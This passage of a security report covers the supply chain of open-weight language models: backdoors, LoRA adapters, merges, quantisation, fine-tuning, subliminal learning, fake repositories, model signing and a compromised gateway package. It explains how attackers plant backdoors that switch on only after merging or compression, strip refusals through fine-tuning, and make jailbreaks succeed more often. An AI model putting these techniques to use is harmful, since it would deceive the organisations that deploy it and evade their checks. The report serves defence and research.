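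Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁)

The attacker's training run has therefore taught the model the rule V from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the run and learn V equally well.

Kaneko's experiments on four models with seven to nine billion weights fit this. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was built to be cryptographically hard.

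However, the defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor. A team checking a new download has none, though it might get some after an incident. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting whether a model has a backdoor, and it does not cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

No scan can therefore certify that a set of weights is free of backdoors. Scanning can still catch attacks that take less effort, which forces an attacker to work harder and accept a less reliable backdoor. The theorem applies only to what a defender can learn by examining the model, so it doesn't limit evidence about who trained the model and what happened to it afterwards.

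### Whether anyone has found one in a popular model

None of these studies reports a confirmed, deliberately planted backdoor in the weights of a widely used public model. For their experiments, researchers poisoned the models in *Sleeper Agents*, *ToxScreen* and Microsoft's tests. PoisonGPT was a demonstration that its makers announced. The malicious GGUF models of November 2026 were real attacks, but their hidden instructions were in the chat templates. DeepSeek-R1 is widely used, but the cause of its weaker code remains unknown.

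The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. An analyst who finds malicious code in a pickle file can point to the command and the address it contacts. A backdoor in the weights provides no such proof, and even a trigger that works every time could have come from careless training data. Microsoft's published test covered 13 clean models, far too few to estimate how many of the millions on Hugging Face contain a backdoor.

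## Risks in adapted, merged and compressed models

A sound model can become harmful if someone adapts, merges or compresses it between its release and its use by an organisation. The developer's tests don't cover the modified version.

### How many downloads are copies

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face up to August 2025. Three accounts that mainly repackage other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received more than 22% of recent downloads. Among the most popular models, which the researchers labelled by hand, 21% of downloads went to fine-tuned models, 16% to models with continued pretraining and 4% to quantised ones. Only 7% went to models that had gone through two or more rounds of changes.

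Chains of derived models can be long. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations, and found other families with chains of nearly 40 generations. Their family trees rely on uploaders naming the parent model, which is optional. *modelDNA* (2026) cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the hub have no parent listed.

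| Change | What happens to the weights | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | A small correction is added to some of them | New behaviour appears although the base model's file is intact |
| Merge | Several models' weights are combined | One contributor's backdoor survives, or parts that were harmless separately become harmful together |
| Quantisation | Each weight is rounded to one of a few values | Behaviour that was absent at full precision appears |
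| Fine-tuning | New examples shift them | The model stops refusing some harmful requests |
| Distillation | Another model's output shifts them | The student acquires traits that its training text does not show |

### How a few megabytes change a large model

Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves a table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

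If W is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The rank r is usually small. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also includes a scaling factor, which the formula above absorbs into B.

Suppose W is a three-by-three table and the rank is 1, so that the six numbers stored in B and A determine the change to each of W's nine entries. If B is the column (2, 0, 1) and A is the row (0.1, 0, −0.3), then BA has the rows (0.2, 0, −0.6), (0, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, −0.3).

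The saving grows with the size of the table. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter for it needs only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. An adapter that changes two such tables in each of 32 layers has 4.2 million numbers and takes up 8.4 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for a base model with eight billion weights.

A low-rank adapter file is small, but it can change every weight in the matrices it applies to. The low rank limits only the pattern of those changes, and rank 1 can be enough to do harm. The PoisonGPT edit, W + u·vᵀ, has the same form as a rank-1 adapter for a single matrix.

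van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, show how far an adapter can move an answer. They trained rank-8 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B, using the same method but different data. When they asked the model which politician it preferred, it named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers with one kind of adapter and about 78% with another.

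OWASP points out that some serving programs, including vLLM, can download an adapter and apply it to a running model. The base model's hash still matches the developer's, so a check of that file alone would pass. A reviewer needs to check the adapter's origin and test it together with the base model.

### What survives a merge

People merge models to combine skills without further training. A common method starts from the base weights W₀ and adds a share of each contributor's changes:

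W_merged = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀)

For example, a weight might be 0.50 in the base model, 0.52 in an honest contributor's model and 0.70 in an attacker's. If the merge adds half of each contributor's change to the base weight, the result is 0.50 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.61. The merged model keeps half of the attacker's change, so the backdoor survives if it still works at half strength. An attacker who expects a merge can train the backdoor to withstand this dilution.

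*Merge Hijacking* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which a victim merges a malicious model with clean models trained for other tasks. According to *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026), earlier attacks of this kind targeted image classifiers, and *Merge Hijacking* extended them to language models that classify text. Its results are therefore weaker evidence about assistants that write long answers.

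Merging can also create a backdoor that none of the contributing models has. The harmful behaviour might depend on two changes, one in each model, so testing either model alone would not reveal it. The MergeBackdoor attack works this way, but the attacker must control all the models in the merge, which is unlikely when a user picks them from a public hub. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) presents a related method, TrojanMerge, that makes a merged model lose its safety training.

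Merged models have become less popular, so fewer users face these attacks. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues labelled by hand, merged models' share of downloads fell from 3.8% in 2023 to 1.3% in 2025. Anyone who uses a merged model should test it directly, because clean results for the models it was made from don't rule out either kind of attack.

### Models that misbehave only when compressed

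Quantisation rounds weights to a limited set of values. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore move a full-precision weight anywhere between 0.25 and 0.35 without changing the compressed model. By adjusting billions of weights this way, the attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after rounding.

In 2024, Egashira and colleagues first showed that an attacker can build a language model that behaves well until it is compressed with simple rounding methods, and then becomes harmful. The attacker trains a harmful model, calculates how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value, and retrains the model to behave well within those limits.

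*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to the most widely used quantisation methods for GGUF files. These methods choose the permitted values for each block of weights to keep rounding errors small. An attacker therefore can't calculate the exact limits, but the researchers found that estimates were good enough.

They altered Llama-3.1-8B in three ways, each intended to work with nine GGUF formats at once. The table gives their results, and its last column shows the range across the nine formats.

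| Measure | Original model | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code with no detected security flaw | 71.5% | 100% | 11–44% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21–32% |
| Answers that mention a chosen brand | 0.1% | 0.9% | 24–86% |

At full precision, the model altered to write insecure code looked safer than the original, so a careful user might have preferred it. The researchers also altered four small chat models to make them easier to jailbreak. Jailbreaks succeeded at most 15% of the time at full precision, but 75% to 94% after 4-bit quantisation.

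A volunteer who quantises an altered model by the normal procedure activates its hidden behaviour without knowing it. GGUF quantisation takes more computing than simple rounding, so volunteers often do it and upload the results for others.

This attack is easier to detect than most backdoors if the tester tests the compressed model, because that model misbehaves on ordinary requests and there is no secret trigger to find. The same tests on the full-precision model would miss the problem.

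Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them can also disrupt the attack. In Egashira and colleagues' tests, this restored code security to the original model's level. However, Qwen2.5-3B needed ten times as much noise as Llama-3.1-8B, and too much noise made the models less capable, so whoever quantises a model has to find the right amount by experiment.

### Safety lost through harmless fine-tuning

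Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody intends it and the training data contain nothing harmful. Researchers usually measure the loss by sending the model a set of harmful requests, H, and having a second model judge the answers:

unsafe-answer rate = number of unsafe answers / number of requests in H

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses this measure and notes that the rate is, by design, close to zero in a model that has just had safety training.

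*RefusalGuard* (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Both became substantially less safe, though the loss was smaller than after training on harmful examples. Checking the training data for harmful content would not have predicted this loss, because the mathematics problems contain none.

The loss of safety also varies between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two datasets of everyday instructions and answers. Models tuned in the same way, with only random differences between runs, received different harmfulness scores. A company that repeats its fine-tuning with the same data and settings therefore needs to test the new model.

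Counting refusals can miss some of the damage from fine-tuning. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini still refused many harmful requests after fine-tuning, but some of its other answers contained threats or sexual insults that the researchers had not seen from the original model. A model can also appear safe because fine-tuning has left it unable to give a useful answer. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) therefore measures compliance and harmfulness separately.

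Some of the highest unsafe-answer rates come from small models trained to reason step by step. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), two such models with 1.5 billion weights gave unsafe answers 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 6% to 22% for small models trained to follow instructions. The study compared different models, not the same ones before and after reasoning training, so it doesn't show how much of the gap that training caused. A third reasoning model gave unsafe answers 15% to 18% of the time, but many of its answers were missing, so the lower rate doesn't show that it refused more often.

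Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* lists earlier explanations that attribute this to a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings, or the way small weight changes affect the model's errors. It argues instead that fine-tuning disrupts an internal mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. Until researchers settle the question, an organisation can't safely assume that a particular dataset or setting will leave refusals intact.

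Someone can also remove safeguards deliberately. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to remove its safety features, while training it to excel at insurance work and score well on safety benchmarks. Users therefore need tests that the uploader could not have prepared for.

### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's output, often to make a smaller or cheaper model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

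In the basic experiment, the teacher receives a system prompt that begins "You love owls" and then continues sequences of numbers. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait or is in the wrong format. A student that starts from the same model as the teacher then trains on the remaining numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher. The effect also appeared when the teacher produced code or written reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was a tendency towards harmful behaviour.

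van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal experiment with open-weight models. The adapter that made Qwen name Donald Trump in 78% of answers had learned from number sequences alone. The effect was uneven, though. It was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training meant to favour them.

Inspecting the training data may not reveal the trait. A reviewer reading numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas would see nothing about pandas. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish these numbers from ordinary ones, and it achieved an AUC of 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. A more powerful classifier might do better.

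Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the shared starting point. Suppose teacher and student both start with weights θ₀, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change Δ. Let J describe how the model's output on some input responds to small changes in its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

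Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative for any input. Even when the student imitates only numbers, its first step can't move it away from the teacher's change and usually moves it closer. This simplified argument covers only small steps and doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will transfer. It also fails if the two models start from different weights, because the student's weights then have no fixed relation to Δ.

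Subliminal transfer is far stronger when the teacher and student share a base model, but a shared base is not strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many more combinations, with smaller models, and found some transfer between different models. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control student did, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. Between Pythia and OLMo models, only 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

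Training methods may matter too. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended on the adapter's rank and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues still saw it after training all 160 million weights of a model. The models Nief and colleagues used were at least 25 times larger and already trained for chat, so it remains unclear how much full training protects models of the size organisations use.

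A trait can also depend on the system prompt. One student model in Nief and colleagues' experiments named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the prompt used in its training, but in 0.9% under another. An organisation that tests a model with one prompt and deploys it with another could miss such a trait.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors can also pass from teacher to student. The teacher is therefore part of the student's supply chain, even though the organisation using the student never downloads the teacher. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced 409 models, datasets and other components behind Olmo 3 Instruct, some of them eight steps back. Shared base models are common. A Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, so a team that fine-tunes a Qwen model on another model's output may well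 be using a teacher from the same family.

### Conversion services and the file to test

Conversion services change model files for other people, so they are suppliers too. Hugging Face's SFConvertbot, for example, converts models to safetensors and sends the result to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept. If an attacker uses harmful code in a pickle file to take over the service during conversion, they can tamper with other people's models through changes that appear to come from a trusted account.

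The security company HiddenLayer published an attack on a model conversion service, and OWASP lists it. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* reports that attackers exploited the service's bot, SFConvertbot, but OWASP's account suggests a demonstration by researchers and mentions no victims. The safetensors format would not have protected users, because it keeps out executable code but not altered weights.

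A test result applies only to the exact file tested. An organisation that tests a model at full precision and deploys a 4-bit copy has not tested the model it deploys. Results for one compressed version don't apply to another either. Egashira and colleagues' brand-promoting model mentioned the brand in 24% of answers in one GGUF format and 86% in another, although both versions were made from the same weights.

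An organisation can avoid relying on a conversion service by quantising the developer's official weights itself, on an isolated machine. It should choose the version it will deploy before the main round of testing, and test it with the adapter, chat template and system prompt it will use. It should also record the hashes of all these files with the results, so it can check later whether any have changed. If any have, the organisation needs to repeat the tests, even if the model's name and version number are the same.

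## Checking who made a model and whether it was altered

People tend to choose a download by its name, description and popularity, and an attacker can fake all three. In May 2026 somebody did this with Privacy Filter, an open-weight OpenAI model that finds and removes personal information in text. OpenAI had released the real model in April as `openai/privacy-filter`, according to The Hacker News (2026). The impostor's repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, reached first place in Hugging Face's list of trending models.

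### The fake Privacy Filter

The security company HiddenLayer found the repository on 7 May. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the repository's model card as a near-verbatim copy of OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. But its instructions differed, telling users to download the repository and run a script.

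The script, `loader.py`, began with decoy code that imitated model training. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it. On Windows, this led to an information stealer, a program that collects saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed without any message. Switching off `trust_remote_code` would not have prevented this, because users ran the script themselves.

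The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. This is good evidence that the likes were fake, but HiddenLayer doesn't give a similar breakdown of the downloads or a count of infected machines.

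The easiest check would have been to look at the account name. A user who started from OpenAI's announcement instead of the trending list would have had the right name to compare it with. Comparing the files with those in OpenAI's repository would have exposed the added scripts. Reading `loader.py` might also have revealed the attack, although the attacker had encoded the address the script contacted and given the harmful function a name that suggested it verified checksums.

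HiddenLayer found six more repositories, under the account `anthfu`, with a script that did almost the same thing. The `loader.py` in these repositories had a different hash, so a search for the first file's hash would have missed it. HiddenLayer found the link through shared followers, and both scripts fetched their command from the same address.

### When a trusted name changes hands

A user can also get the wrong model despite typing the correct name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its account and model name, and if the owner deletes the account, anyone can register the account name again. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) shows how an attacker can exploit this by registering the abandoned account name, uploading a malicious model under the old model's name, and waiting for programs that still request it.

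After an ordinary deletion, requests for the model fail until the attacker takes the name, which gives users some warning. Users get no such warning if the owner first transferred the model to another account, as might happen when one company buys another, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and programs keep working. If the old owner deletes its account and an attacker registers the account name, the attacker's model replaces the redirect.

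Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google still listed as verified although their owners' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of those account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container that ran the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They removed the harmful code afterwards.

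Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names an attacker could register, some of them in default settings and example notebooks. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. In September 2025 they wrote that the wider risk remained, because any program that requests a model by name alone is exposed.

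### What each check establishes

An impostor can list hashes that match malicious files, so a hash is useful only if it comes from the developer through a separate channel or from the organisation's own records of the version it tested.

Pinning a revision also guards against a re-registered account, because Hugging Face identifies each version by a hash that depends on the repository's contents. The account's new owner can't simply give a different model the old hash, so a pinned download will fail instead of fetching the attacker's version. The pin has to be the full hash, because a repository's owner can point a label such as "main" at any version.

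Pinning does not protect a user who picks the wrong repository. It would not even have kept the fake Privacy Filter's behaviour from changing, because the owner could change the command on the text-sharing site without touching the repository. Saraf and Balassiano also advise organisations to keep a scanned copy of important models in their own storage in case the original disappears.

The table compares hashes and pinning with digital signatures and with attestations, which are signed statements about how somebody produced a file.

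| Check | What a pass establishes | Fake Privacy Filter | Re-registered account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash obtained from the developer | The file is the one the developer listed | Caught | Caught |
| Pinned revision | The version is the same as last time | Missed, if the user pinned the fake | Caught |
| Signature from the expected publisher | That party signed these exact files | Caught | Caught |
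| Attestation from a trusted builder | The builder recorded these inputs and steps | Caught | Caught |

The last two rows apply only if the user refuses any model without a valid signature or attestation. A user who did this today would also refuse most genuine models, because few publishers provide either.

### Signing and verifying a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a common format for model signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers all of a model's files. This matters because an attacker can change a model's behaviour through its chat template alone. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) states that existing integrity checks rarely cover templates and configuration files.

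The format works with ordinary keys and certificates, but the default is Sigstore, a free signing service that open-source developers already use for software. Its advantage is that publishers have no long-lived secret key to protect. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how it works. A publisher who signs a folder called `example-model` goes through these steps:

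1. The signing program computes a hash for every file in the folder and lists each file's path beside its hash.
2. The publisher logs in with an account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which confirms the publisher's identity to Sigstore.
3. The program creates a pair of keys for this one occasion. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's identity and typically expires after about ten minutes.
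4. The program signs the list of hashes with the private key, which the publisher never needs again.
5. Sigstore records the event in a public log to which it can only add entries, and returns a proof that the entry is there.
6. The program saves the list, signature, certificate and proof in a small file, `model.sig`, which the publisher uploads with the model.

The log arranges the hashes of its entries in a tree, so the proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries.

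The publisher runs the first of these commands and the user runs the second:

```
model_signing sign example-model

model_signing verify example-model --signature model.sig
    --identity EXPECTED_PUBLISHER --identity_provider EXPECTED_PROVIDER
```

The verifying program checks the signature and the certificate and confirms that the log contains the event. It then hashes the user's copy of the files and compares the results with the signed list. If someone has edited one line of the chat template, the template's hash no longer matches and verification fails, even though the weights are intact.

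The check depends on the user supplying the correct identity for the expected signer. The impostor behind the fake Privacy Filter could have opened a Google account and signed every file. Verification would then succeed for a user who copied the identity from the impostor's page, but fail for one who entered OpenAI's. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* documentation (2025) notes that verification has no sensible default settings for this reason.

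The public log helps catch misuse of a real publisher's identity. If a thief takes over a company's signing account, the thief's signatures will be valid, but they will also appear in the log, where the company can notice them only if it is watching. Google (2025) adds that the log prevents anyone from secretly serving a different signed version to one chosen victim.

Signing most models takes little time. Meiklejohn and colleagues signed the 30-gigabyte repository of Llama-3.1-8B in about 1.5 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors. Llama-3.1-405B, with nearly 2.3 terabytes of files, took 32 minutes. Nearly all of this time was spent on hashing, which the user has to repeat to verify the model. The other verification steps added about 6 milliseconds.

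### How many models carry a signature

Hugging Face lets publishers sign each change to a repository with their own key. The available figures cover this older method, not signatures in the OpenSSF format. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 repositories, or 0.21%. In 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues put the share below 2%, citing two earlier studies.

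The older method was also hard for outsiders to check. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on Hugging Face's own "verified" label because the hub did not then show its users' public keys. Such a label is little help to a user who worries that someone has compromised the hub.

Software developers have had similar trouble with signing. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, dropped an old form of signing after few developers used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. Maven Central, which distributes Java packages, made signatures compulsory. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that model hubs sign models by default during upload. This would probably get more models signed quickly, but if the hub also vouched for the publisher's identity, someone who took over a hub account might be able to sign as its owner.

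NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The catalogue includes NVIDIA's copies of other developers' models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on these copies identifies NVIDIA as the distributor but does not show that the original developer approved them.

### Why a signed model can still be harmful

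The signing program hashes a model's bytes without running the model, so it would sign a backdoored model in the same way as a clean one. Meiklejohn and colleagues say that a signature alone gives the user "no information about what a model actually does". If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned web pages and then signs it, every copy will pass verification.

After something goes wrong, a signature identifies who released the model, and the publisher can't easily deny releasing it. It also rules out tampering between the publisher and the user, so an investigator who finds a backdoor in a correctly signed model can focus on the publisher's training and release process.

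### Attestations about how a model was made

The best-known attestation scheme for software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what SLSA records contain: who or what ran the build, the instructions and settings, and the hashes of everything the build used.

Attestations could help users of adapted and compressed copies, who usually can't see the steps between the original and the download. An attestation for a quantised copy could give the hash of the official weights used as input, the version and settings of the conversion program, and the hash of the resulting file. The user would then need to trust the machine that did the conversion, but no longer the uploader's account of it. Sigstore's documentation mentions a separate project that creates such records for models built on GitHub or Google Cloud.

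Attestations are weaker evidence about training. A hash of the training data identifies the data but doesn't show whether it was poisoned, and few developers will publish the data for others to inspect. Researchers have designed cryptographic proofs that let a developer keep its data private while showing that it trained a model as claimed. Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no such system had yet proved practical for large models.

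One proposal is for each developer to publish a short cryptographic commitment to its list of training data. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't on the list without revealing the rest. If investigators discovered a set of poisoned web pages, they could ask each developer to prove whether those pages were on its list. A dishonest developer could still commit to one set of documents and train on another.

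### Testing a model's ancestry

When a publisher provides no signature or attestation, a model's weights or answers may still show which model it was derived from. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) divides the methods for tracing this into those that use only a model's output, those that compare stored weights, and those that run the model and examine its internal activity.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of the first kind, which sends the same prompts to the suspect model and the claimed parent and reports descent if their answers agree more often than expected for unrelated models. The test can miss a heavily altered child, and it can wrongly link two models that resemble each other for reasons other than descent.

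In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 160 real parent-descendant pairs and 2,400 unrelated pairs. It raised one false alarm (0.04%), so a match is fairly strong evidence of descent, but the test missed 14 of the real pairs (8.75%).

This shows that two models are related, but not which came first. Li and colleagues' own method infers the order by comparing weights. It treats each model as a point whose coordinates are its weights, and uses a third model from the same family as a reference. From each of the two models, it draws one arrow to the other model and one to the reference, then computes the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

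A toy family with only two weights per model shows why. The parent is at (0, 0), its child at (3, 0), and the witness, a second child, at (0, 4). Seen from the parent, the arrows are (3, 0) and (0, 4), which form a right angle, so the cosine is 0. Seen from the first child, the arrows are (−3, 0) and (−3, 4), and

cosine = ((−3)·(−3) + 0·4) / (3·5) = 0.6

The two child models moved away from the parent in unrelated directions, as separately fine-tuned models tend to. The direction from either child to its sibling therefore partly matches the direction from that child to the parent.

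The rule can fail. Let u be the change that turned the parent into the child, v the change that produced the witness, and ρ the cosine between u and v. The parent has the lower value only if

ρ < ‖u‖ / (2‖v‖)

This condition can fail when the child is lightly tuned and the witness is heavily tuned. If the child's change is a tenth as large as the witness's, the method gives the wrong answer whenever ρ is above 0.05.

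The method picked the right parent in 95.3% of decisions on 176 language models from 16 families. It was less reliable at distinguishing a parent and child from two siblings, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. Li and colleagues took the correct answers from what publishers had declared on Hugging Face, so any false declarations would have distorted the results. The method needs the models' weights and assumes that the user already knows the models are related.

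Ancestry tests help detect when an uploader names the wrong base model or presents an adapted model as original work. They can't show that a descendant is safe. If someone plants a backdoor in a Qwen model, the result is still a Qwen descendant and should pass the test.

### What an AI bill of materials contains

An organisation with dozens of models needs a record of them, and an AI bill of materials is a machine-readable one. If a publisher announces that one of its models is compromised, the organisation can search its records for that model. It can also find the models derived from it, if the records show which model each one was derived from.

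Two formats dominate. CycloneDX comes from OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation, and both began as inventories of ordinary software before adding fields for models and datasets. This is a shortened CycloneDX entry for an invented model:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [{
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "supplier": {"name": "Example Lab"},
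    "name": "example-8b-chat",
    "version": "3f1c9a2",
    "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/example-8b-chat@3f1c9a2",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b74..."}],
    "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
    "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
      {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "example-8b-base"}
    ]}
  }]
}
```

The `purl` field gives the model's location and exact version in a standard form. The hash lets a program match the entry to a file on disk, and `pedigree` names the model from which this one was derived. A full entry would also have a `modelCard` part, with the training datasets, test results and known limitations.

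### How complete the real ones are

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an OWASP tool to create bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool fills in whatever it can find in the model's repository and scores the result out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

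| Group of fields | Points available | Average share filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as supplier and purpose | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts, such as name, version and licence | 20 | 81.8% |
| Model-card information, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 19.5% |
| Links to code, papers and other sources | 10 | 68.0% |

The average score makes these documents look more useful than they are. The required fields include the format's version and the document's serial number, which the tool can supply for any model, so every model starts with 20 points. The fields that would help a security team are often empty. About 73% of the entries had a licence and 39% named a dataset. Only 211 had a description with real content, though this may partly reflect how the tool reads model cards.

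The score also measures only whether fields are filled in, not whether their contents are true. The tool takes its information from the repository, so a bill of materials for the fake Privacy Filter would have repeated much of what the impostor copied from OpenAI, and might have scored as well as one for the real model.

A record made during training is better evidence than one assembled later from an uploader's claims. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, a research system that writes and signs a model's bill of materials while the model trains, and includes hashes of the datasets and the finished model. An organisation can keep a similar record of its own downloads by noting the hash, source and revision when it approves a model, and marking unknown fields as unknown.

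### What official guidance and law require

Government guidance has paid more attention to data than to weights. In May 2025 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, published *AI Data Security*. This voluntary guidance advises organisations to track where their training data came from, check it with hashes and authenticate changes with digital signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, covers models more directly in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), which presents signing as the first step towards tamper-proof records of how a model was made.

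Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems with those models. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations and include details listed in an annex, such as the architecture, the licence, and the type and origin of the training data. The annex does not require file hashes or a signature, so a company could receive all the required documents and still be unable to tell whether its copy of the model is genuine.

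The duty also has an exception for models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Many of the models organisations download from a hub fall under this exception. For those, a company may have little information beyond what the publisher chose to write in the model card.

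## Software packages, serving programs and model hubs

A company can download a genuine, clean model and still have its passwords stolen through the software that runs the model. That software often comes from dozens of suppliers, most of which the company did not choose.

### The software between a user and a model

Suppose a company runs a chatbot for its staff on its own servers. When somebody types a question, the chat application sends it to a gateway, a program that lets applications call many models in the same way. The gateway forwards the question to a serving program, which keeps the model in memory and answers requests from many users. The serving program uses a model library to build the model, and the library uses numerical packages to do the arithmetic.

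| Layer | Example | Job | What an attacker could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | AnythingLLM | Shows the chat window and stores conversations | Conversations and uploaded documents |
| Gateway | LiteLLM | Passes each request to the right model | Keys for every model provider the company uses |
| Serving program | vLLM | Runs the model | Every prompt and answer |
| Model library | Transformers | Builds the model from its files | Whatever the serving program can reach |
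| Numerical packages | PyTorch, NumPy | Do the arithmetic | Whatever the serving program can reach |

An attacker who controls any of these layers does not need to alter the weights. A package runs with the permissions of the program that loads it, so a tampered numerical package can read any password that the serving program can.

Each package also depends on others, which often have dependencies of their own. Few developers know what is at the end of a long dependency chain. Ma and colleagues started with 6,089 libraries that applications on Hugging Face listed as requirements, and found another 2,773 that those libraries needed. Nearly half of the dependency chains were seven levels deep, and the longest had 15.

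### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two altered versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says both contained code for stealing credentials. In 1.82.7, the code was in the file that runs the gateway, so it started when a program loaded that file.

Version 1.82.8 also had a start-up file. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that Python ran this file whenever it started on a system with the package installed. A script unrelated to language models could therefore set off the theft.

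The code collected environment variables, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens, cloud credentials and SSH keys, which give access to other machines. It encrypted them and sent them to an address that resembled the project's own. The malware also installed itself so that it could survive a restart, according to an NHS Digital alert about the attack (2026).

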